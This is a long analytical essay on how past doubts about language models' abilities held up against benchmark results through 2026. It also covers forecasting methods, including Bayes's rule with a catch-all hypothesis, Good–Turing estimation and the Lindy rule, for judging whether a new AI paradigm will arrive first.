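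Between 2022 and 2025, well-known researchers publicly doubted that language models could do certain specific things. Most of the doubts discussed below have proved wrong, some within a year or two. The main exceptions concern robots and the physical world.

### Claims that a test could settle

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. A machine trained on text would never learn it, he said, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023 OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. (LeCun's remark was on the internet by then, so one right answer proves little, but the models coped with variants of the question as well.)

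LeCun made a more general argument in talks in 2023. Suppose each token a language model writes has probability *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, the chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed without a redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a wrong step and go back. Mathematics tests this severely because one bad step can ruin a proof. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s.

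Planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan or check their own work without outside help. In his group's best-known test, a model has to plan a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. A "mystery" version gives the actions misleading names so that familiar phrasing doesn't help. Before September 2024, the best language model solved 63% of the ordinary problems, and none solved more than 5% of the disguised ones. An early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, then solved 98% and 53%, respectively. It still failed most problems that needed long plans, and in July 2025 Jensen and colleagues cited the group's work as evidence of a significant limitation.

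Chollet's doubts came with a test, the ARC-AGI puzzles he published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised facts help little. In June 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than a million dollars in prizes, Chollet called language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI. Over four years, larger models had raised the score only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. That December OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, scored 76%, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough.

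He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have since released two harder tests. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player must explore, build a model of how the game responds, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it (Kamradt, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve all the games. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the leading models' latest scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

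| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 96% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard setup | under 1% (all frontier models, March 2026) | 70% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), November 2026 |

Models took five years to beat the first test and less than two to beat the second. Chollet was right each time that the models of the day lacked something people have, and he has twice found a new way to show it. But a forecaster who treated any of these gaps as a lasting limit would have been wrong fairly soon.

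The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict how far AI would soon get with unsolved problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

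Marcus had been more careful in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be able to do in 2029. He listed five tasks and said he would concede if AI managed three:

- follow a film and explain what is going on;
- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

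The last of these now looks close. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Nobody has shown a robot that can cook in a stranger's kitchen. A list like this is much more useful than a slogan because some of its items can turn out right and others wrong.

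The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

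The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. But humans took the top four places in the individual rankings, so the claim about the *best* forecasters may still be narrowly true.

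Some checkable doubts have held up. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly offered to bet him a million dollars that it would not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's prediction as a miss. Marcus correctly doubted a near-term deadline, and doubts of that kind have held up much better than claims that a system will never do something.

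### Robots and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun still doubts that language models will lead to transformative capability, though he now concedes more than his opponents usually mention. At a conference in Paris in July, Dina reports, he said language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. In Seoul in October, he noted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams but said it lacks a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, according to The Korea Herald's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026). He added that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly repeats existing human knowledge, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

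LeCun's best evidence is what machines still fail to do. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that no robot can match what a 10-year-old does without training, and that no car has reached "level five", the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive in hours. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas and conditions their operators have approved. LeCun made the same comparisons in 2024, and these doubts have outlasted nearly all the others.

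He proposes to fill the gap with a joint-embedding predictive architecture. In rough outline, one network turns camera input into a compact list of numbers, and a second network uses that list and a possible action to predict the list for the next moment. Training rewards predictions that match the list the first network produces from the real next moment, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and picks the actions whose predicted results come closest to its goal.

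LeCun also argues from quantities of data that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as 凤凰网 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes. So a small child has already seen as much raw data as the largest models read.

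This compares amounts of raw data, which is a poor guide to how much can be learned from them. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text contains what somebody thought worth writing down. Children blind from birth miss almost all of those 115 terabytes and still learn to reason about the world. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and the leading companies already train theirs on images and other data.

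Recent results with robots are better than LeCun's examples suggest, but they don't meet his standard. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test closer to the point in dispute, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

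A production line repeats the same few movements, and nobody would want a household robot that failed four times in ten. Still, a 61% success rate would be surprising for a system that knew nothing about physical cause and effect. LeCun's claim has become weaker since 2022, and much easier to defend. He said then that a model trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on, but he now says that models don't understand such things reliably.

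LeCun's own company does not treat the two approaches as mutually exclusive either. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido proposed that factory robots combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, which quickly chooses movements. Garrido cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks. Vision-language-action models are usually built on pretrained language models, so if this combination worked, it would be hard to say which camp had won.

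AI may be better at proving theorems than at loading a dishwasher because a computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, which lets developers train a model on millions of attempts. Robots learn more slowly, because every real attempt takes time and may break something. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly expects the new models to do best where answers can be verified, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. LeCun's explanation is instead that mathematics and code are predictable sequences, and most of the real world is not. That seems doubtful for an open problem, whose proof nobody could predict.

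If that explanation is right, the surviving doubts are about slow and expensive feedback, which simulation or more robots might overcome without a new paradigm, although they won't be enough if LeCun is right.

The gap also matters less for transformative capability than for AGI. Even if LeCun is right about all the things a 10-year-old can do and language models can't, language models could still be the first to reach transformative capability by doing the work of scientists, as long as people or ordinary laboratory machines carried out the experiments.

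### How far the forecasts missed

Individual critics are easy to pick out after the fact, so it helps to look at numerical forecasts from larger groups. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. On four questions about AI benchmarks that could be scored by 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 in 2025, enough for gold.

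The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects. The superforecasters' general skill didn't help them with AI, possibly because they rely on past rates of change.

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored a later set of forecasts, including his own, against what had happened by October 2026. He found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less.

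| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
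| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most other panelists' but still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

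He attributes his errors to two mistakes that other forecasters could learn from. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he predicted a pace between the new trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores on these benchmarks rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved may be about to climb steeply.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive when it came out in 2025, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth yet.

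AI Forecast Ledger appears to contradict this. By August 2026 it listed five prominent predictions as settled, and four had failed because AI did less than predicted. One was Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. But five cases is very few, and the site covers the most prominent predictions, mainly bold claims by famous people, while Todd's evidence comes largely from panels that answered set questions. The two records are compatible if bold promises about jobs and dates tend to fail while ordinary forecasts of what models can do tend to be too low.

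Nearly all of these errors are about how fast the current paradigm advances, so they affect predictions of which paradigm will reach transformative capability. Experts who expect the current paradigm to take decades to solve a famous problem will also expect its rivals to have decades to overtake it.

### What researchers think of the route

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language processing, most of them active publishing researchers, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Only 17% agreed with a strong statement about scaling, which said that bigger versions of established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important problem in the field.

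Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer, and the average guess was that 47% would agree. So a large majority doubted that scaling was enough but believed that about half the field disagreed with them, presumably because the enthusiasts were disproportionately loud or well funded.

This shows that the field's apparent excitement can be a poor guide to expert opinion. It also complicates the story about dismissed approaches. Most specialists in 2022 had not bet on scaling, although many of them worked on large models anyway, and a future historian might wrongly conclude that nearly everyone had.

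About half the respondents also agreed that some important applications would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, or strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading models of 2026 have no grammar built in. The statement about scaling is harder to judge because it covers the whole century, and because "established techniques" in 2022 did not include today's reasoning models.

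The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a more direct question in a survey for a March 2025 report by a panel of its members. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

This figure has several weaknesses as evidence of the field's view of the current paradigm. People chose whether to respond. "Current approaches" can mean only the large pretrained models of 2024, or it can include reinforcement learning and agents. A respondent who thought these approaches needed one more component could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The question was also about AGI, not transformative capability.

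The answers also predate nearly all of the results in the tables above. The December 2024 survey that Todd cites polled a different but overlapping population at almost the same time, and its median forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late. That is some reason to discount the AAAI majority's view but not to ignore it, because predicting where a method will eventually stall takes a different skill from predicting how quickly it will pass the next test.

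Sarma and colleagues note that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. But rewording the question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as that change. None of these surveys included a question about how likely it is that such machines will come from an approach nobody has described.

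### The paradigm or the additions to it?

When a system passes a test that a critic doubted language models could pass, the critic often replies that the system is something other than a language model. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching for short programs written in ordinary language, which is close to the approach he had recommended. Kambhampati's group calls o1 a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from the systems the group had criticised.

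ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually clean evidence on this because Kamradt tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups. The standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to write. The other also preserves its internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second, which also cost less. OpenAI had already found in July that two settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

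Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the score to the software around the model. That seems too strong, because the software contains no knowledge of the games. It mainly preserves what the model has already worked out, much as a notebook does for a mathematician. Still, a user without the software has a noticeably worse system.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much people other than a model's developers can add to an ordinary model. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available Chinese language model, shrunk to run on modest hardware without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3's games, each agent tries short bursts of actions, then records in files which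 rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The model's parameters never change in response to the test games. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices, none of them decisive alone.

The field as a whole improved just as quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

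Marcus makes the strongest case that the rivals have been vindicated. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Kamradt found Astra making them. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or exactly how the system works.

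He has a point, since many people dismissed the idea that symbols would matter at all. But a system can need symbols without needing a symbolic *design*. The builders of expert systems would recognise Astra's rules but not how it came by them. From what is public, it appears to have learned to write them as a by-product of training, and a person does something similar with pencil and paper.

Case and Danger tested the older design directly in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program has no neural network and searches for short rules that explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It solved 13% of a public set of puzzles for well under a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 32% on the contest leaderboard. These results are impressive for the price and show that the symbolic method solves some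 puzzles the neural one misses, but both scores are far below 91%.

The doubters were right that predicting text, by itself, would stall on tests like these, and GPT-4o's 5% is good evidence of that. But they overestimated what it would take to get past the obstacle. It took further training and better software around the same kind of network, most of which came from the companies that already led the field. Every high-scoring system here whose origins are public belongs to the current paradigm under the rule suggested earlier, which classifies systems by how they are first trained.

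When a critic identifies something that language models lack, a forecaster should also ask how hard it would be to add. Reasoning and memory turned out not to be very hard to add, but nobody knows yet how hard it will be to add physical skill or the ability to keep learning after release.

### A wager on the transformer

One doubt about the route is the subject of a bet between Jonathan Frankle, a researcher known for his work on shrinking neural networks, and Sasha Rush, a language researcher at Cornell. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most standard language-processing tests on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it won't. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the outcome, sets out the proposition.

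With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. The leading companies don't publish their designs in full, but none has announced that it has abandoned the transformer. Forecasters had mostly expected this. On Metaculus, the typical forecast in February 2025 was a 90% chance that transformers would still lead at the deadline, although only 16 people had answered. The probability on Manifold was lower, at 64% in April 2026. One trader there had stopped betting on Rush because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and focus on improving reinforcement learning.

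Rush's side of the bet was defensible. Several research groups have built designs that process long texts with less computation than a transformer, and some large models now use parts of these designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, replaces standard attention in three quarters of its layers with a mechanism that needs less computation. Whether that is "Transformer-like" is a matter of judgement, and if such hybrids take over, the two men might disagree about who won.

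## Putting a probability on an approach nobody has thought of

Rush's side of the bet covers every design that isn't "Transformer-like", including any that nobody has thought of, so he didn't have to name the design that would beat the transformer. Philosophers call this kind of hypothesis a catch-all because it amounts to "none of the above". Betting on a catch-all is easy enough, since people can check on the day the bet ends whether a transformer is still winning. Assigning it a probability beforehand is much harder, and so is deciding how that probability should change as evidence comes in.

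### The missing number in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to give the new probabilities.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave the current paradigm a 60% chance of reaching transformative capability first, the named rivals 25% between them, and a catch-all for everything else 15%. The year then brought very fast progress in language models. The forecaster thinks such a year had a probability of 0.6 if the current paradigm is going to win and 0.3 if a named rival is. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.36 for the current paradigm and 0.075 for the named rivals. The forecaster can't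 do the same for the catch-all without knowing how probable such a year was if something else is going to win. If that probability is 0.1, the current paradigm rises to 80% and the catch-all falls to 3%. If it is 0.6, the current paradigm rises to 69% and the catch-all to 17%.

The forecaster can't calculate the probability because the catch-all covers very different futures. In some, language models stall and somebody finds a replacement, which would make a year like 2026 surprising. In others, researchers use excellent language models to help find the replacement, and a year like 2026 would be expected.

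The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that estimating this likelihood is hopeless, because it would require knowing how science will turn out. He proposed comparing only the hypotheses that people have formulated. In the example, the current paradigm starts 2.4 times as likely as the named rivals, the evidence favours it by two to one, and it ends 4.8 times as likely, whatever the value of the likelihood that can't be estimated. An investor needs only that ratio to choose between a language model company and LeCun's, but the ratio leaves out the approach nobody has thought of.

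Abner Shimony's 1970 account of scientific inference gave the catch-all its place in this debate. He wanted every seriously proposed hypothesis to start with enough probability that good evidence could make it the most probable, and he wanted the catch-all to reserve some probability for ideas not yet proposed. He did not think people could treat the catch-all like an ordinary hypothesis, with a definite likelihood of its own. His approach is an honest way to allow for unknown ideas, but a forecaster who follows it can't say how much probability to reserve for them.

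Another difficulty arises when somebody thinks of a new approach. Bayes's rule covers learning that a known possibility is true or false, but it has no step for adding a possibility. Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes two options that the philosopher John Earman distinguished. One is to "shave off" the new possibility's probability from the catch-all and leave the other probabilities unchanged. The other is to reset all the probabilities.

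Shaving off is tidy but has an odd result when repeated. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new idea takes half of what is left, it falls to 2.5% after three surprises. A forecaster who has been surprised three times then considers a fourth surprise less likely than the first. Ruhmkorff suggests that the catch-all should perhaps go up after a discovery, because the discovery is evidence that people had been missing things.

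Economists and philosophers study this problem under the name "growing awareness". In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, a new possibility may lower the probabilities of the old ones but must leave their ratios unchanged. If world models were twice as likely as program synthesis to reach transformative capability first before the new idea, they should still be twice as likely afterwards.

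The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality doesn't generally require people to keep the ratios between their existing probabilities fixed when they become aware of a new possibility. Suppose a forecaster thinks world models and brain-like algorithms are equally promising, then hears of an untested learning rule that would need continuous video. There is no evidence yet that the rule works, but the forecaster now sees a new way for world models to succeed and may reasonably put them ahead. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, forecasters have no mechanical procedure for revising their probabilities after a surprise, and they can't fully plan for one either.

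Stanford's argument would make the problem worse. Ruhmkorff points out that if some unconceived theory is probably at least as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should start with about as much probability as that best known theory. Even if scientists then refuted every other known theory, the best one would not rise above one half, because the catch-all would still be just as probable.

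AI forecasters are a little better off, because an unconceived design, unlike an unconceived theory, matters only if somebody builds it. Anyone who expects "something else" to reach transformative capability first is therefore making a claim about when it will be built. Dellsén's formula covers a search that has already found nothing, so a forecaster still needs to estimate how often new designs appear.

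### Counting past surprises

Statisticians have a well-tested method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and ten species are represented by a single specimen each, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%.

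The method works because a butterfly that is the only one of its species in the collection is new relative to the rest. If you compare each of the 200 butterflies with the other 199, ten belong to a species that doesn't appear among the others, a rate of ten in 200.

Five approaches have led AI: symbolic programs, expert systems, statistical learning, deep learning and transformers. Each has appeared once, so the estimated probability that the next leading approach will be new is five out of five, or 100%. Jensen and colleagues treat deep learning and transformers as one paradigm. On their count, three of the five observations belong to a kind seen only once, and the estimate falls to 60%. Expert systems were also symbolic programs, and merging those two as well lowers the estimate to 20%.

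So the same history yields 100%, 60% or 20%, depending on how finely one sorts it. Sorting more carefully wouldn't make the estimate reliable, because there are only five observations and each paradigm grew out of the one before, while the method assumes independent draws from an unchanging population. The estimate would also count approaches people have already thought of, because "new" here means any approach that has never led the field, including world models and everything else on today's list of rivals.

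### The Lindy rule

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses only one number, the time since the last big advance. He is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI, that AI needs a new paradigm, and that we therefore have nothing to worry about for a long time. Alexander is willing to grant that AI needs a new paradigm, but he denies that this puts AGI far off.

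He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb named after a New York delicatessen, by which a thing that has lasted some number of years can expect to last about as long again. The version for waiting times is that if the last advance was *T* years ago, the chance of another within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

This follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next. If the next advance is exactly *t* years away, today is a fraction *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the way through the gap, and if it is closer, today is further along. The chance that the next advance is less than *t* years away is therefore one minus that fraction, or *t*/(*T* + *t*).

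Transformers arrived nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance within nine more years is 9/18, or one half. Within three years it is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, 16 years ago, the chance within five years is 5/21, or about 24%. He concludes that even someone who insists that a new paradigm is needed should give a one-in-four chance of getting one in three to five years.

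With *T* at 9, the rule also gives a one-in-ten chance that the next such advance is more than 81 years away.

This is a rule for people who know almost nothing about the process, which suits events that Genewein and colleagues call nearly impossible to predict. But one has to choose which past advance to count from. Here are the chances of a comparable advance within three years, using the dates on Alexander's own list:

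| Last advance of the required size | *T* in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% |

Alexander asks how far back AGI and language models would share a common ancestor, as a biologist might ask about two species. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun's proposed architecture is a deep neural network, so in his view the field went wrong when it turned to language models, and 2017 is the right date. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might require a rarer kind of advance.

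Alexander expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule implies. Easy discoveries run out, but he thinks the growing number of researchers usually makes up for that, and in AI the number has grown at a pace unmatched in any other science. Suppose research effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so. The next three years would then contain about twice as much effort as the last nine. If we apply the rule to effort instead of years, the chance of a transformer-sized advance in those three years rises from 25% to about 66%.

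The growth rate in that calculation is invented, and most of the effort goes into improving the current paradigm. Alexander also treats the rule as a limit on how long the wait can be, which is unwise. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 77% chance of another such advance by 1980. The next advance on his list came in 2010, and the rule would have given a 7% chance of a wait that long.

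### A race against the current paradigm

Inventing a new paradigm isn't enough for it to come first. Suppose the current paradigm would reach transformative capability in *b* years, and that a newcomer needs *d* years of development after somebody invents it. The invention then has to happen within the next *b* − *d* years. Putting that into the Lindy rule gives the newcomer's chance of winning:

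(*b* − *d*) / (*T* + *b* − *d*)

If *d* is as long as *b* or longer, the chance is zero. With *T* at 9, some results are:

| Current paradigm arrives in | Newcomer's development takes | Newcomer's chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 2/11, or 18% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 year | 9/18, or 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 5/14, or 36% |

People who expect the current paradigm to reach transformative capability soon should give an unknown approach little chance of getting there first, even if they think much better designs are possible. If they expect language models to take much longer, they should leave more room for other approaches, which would have more time to be discovered and developed.

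Alexander argues that *d* would be much shorter than the five years between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could train it on an enormous scale almost at once.

He is probably right about the hardware, but development takes more than that. Researchers took years to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger transformer and more training data, and the early recommendations were wrong. A new design would need similar tuning, possibly on chips that don't suit it. AI systems could do much of this work now, so one or two years seems a fair guess for a design that resembles a transformer. For one that needs new chips, five years might be optimistic.

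The race calculation depends most on the assumption that the next paradigm would be good enough. Backpropagation was a major advance in 1986, but AlexNet came 26 years later. If the next paradigm has only a 30% chance of being good enough, the 50% in the table becomes 15%, ignoring any paradigm that arrives later.

The calculation also treats *b*, the number of years the current paradigm needs, as known. If the paradigm is equally likely to need 3 years or 17, the average is still 10, but the newcomer's chance with a *d* of one falls from 50% to 41%. The calculation leaves out rivals that somebody has already invented, such as a dismissed design in an old conference paper. These have a head start because they only need to be developed.

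### If language models stall

The current paradigm may never reach transformative capability, in which case *b* is undefined and only something else can get there. If a permanent stall has a 20% chance, and otherwise *b* is three years and *d* is one, the chance that something else gets there first is 20% plus 18% of the remaining 80%, or about 35%, assuming that something eventually does. More than half of that comes from the stall, so a forecaster should spend at least as much effort on whether language models will stall as on how often new paradigms appear.

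A stall in scaling wouldn't necessarily favour an approach that nobody has thought of. Alexander expects leading laboratories to avoid risky new designs while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then progress resuming from about the same level. The successful approach would then be one that people in the field know about today, at least in outline.

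This argument persuaded some readers. One Astral Codex Ten commenter had believed, following Byrnes, that nobody can turn a system that learns by imitation into one that learns continually, and that nobody can predict how long the alternative will take. The commenter changed their mind at the prospect of every laboratory searching at once. But a large search is reassuring only if the laboratories' existing proposals include one that works. In 1970, for example, researchers had the multi-layer perceptron but no good way to train it.

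The best recent evidence about stalling is the pretraining losses that OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November (Pachocki, 2026). They are measured as log-perplexity, the average loss on text the model has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them.

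*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's log-perplexity, so the gains must come from pretraining.

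In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

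Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory. The steeper line covers only nine months at one company, and skill at predicting code may not carry over to running a biology laboratory. Still, many people expected pretraining to stall first, and it has sped up. That makes a stall in the next few years less likely and a small *b* more likely, and both changes count against unknown approaches. The curve doesn't show what caused the change, so outsiders could already be seeing the effects of a very different kind of network at OpenAI without knowing it.

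### How much did the last new design matter?

A new approach could also win by being so much better that it overcomes a current paradigm's long lead. The transformer is the obvious precedent, and people have tried to measure how much it helped.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied how much less computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. A widely cited estimate from their work is that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also found that adding computing power improved performance even more than better methods did, including the transformer.

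In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the factor of 22,000 came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes combined gave only 7.9-fold, even counting the switch from the older kind of network.

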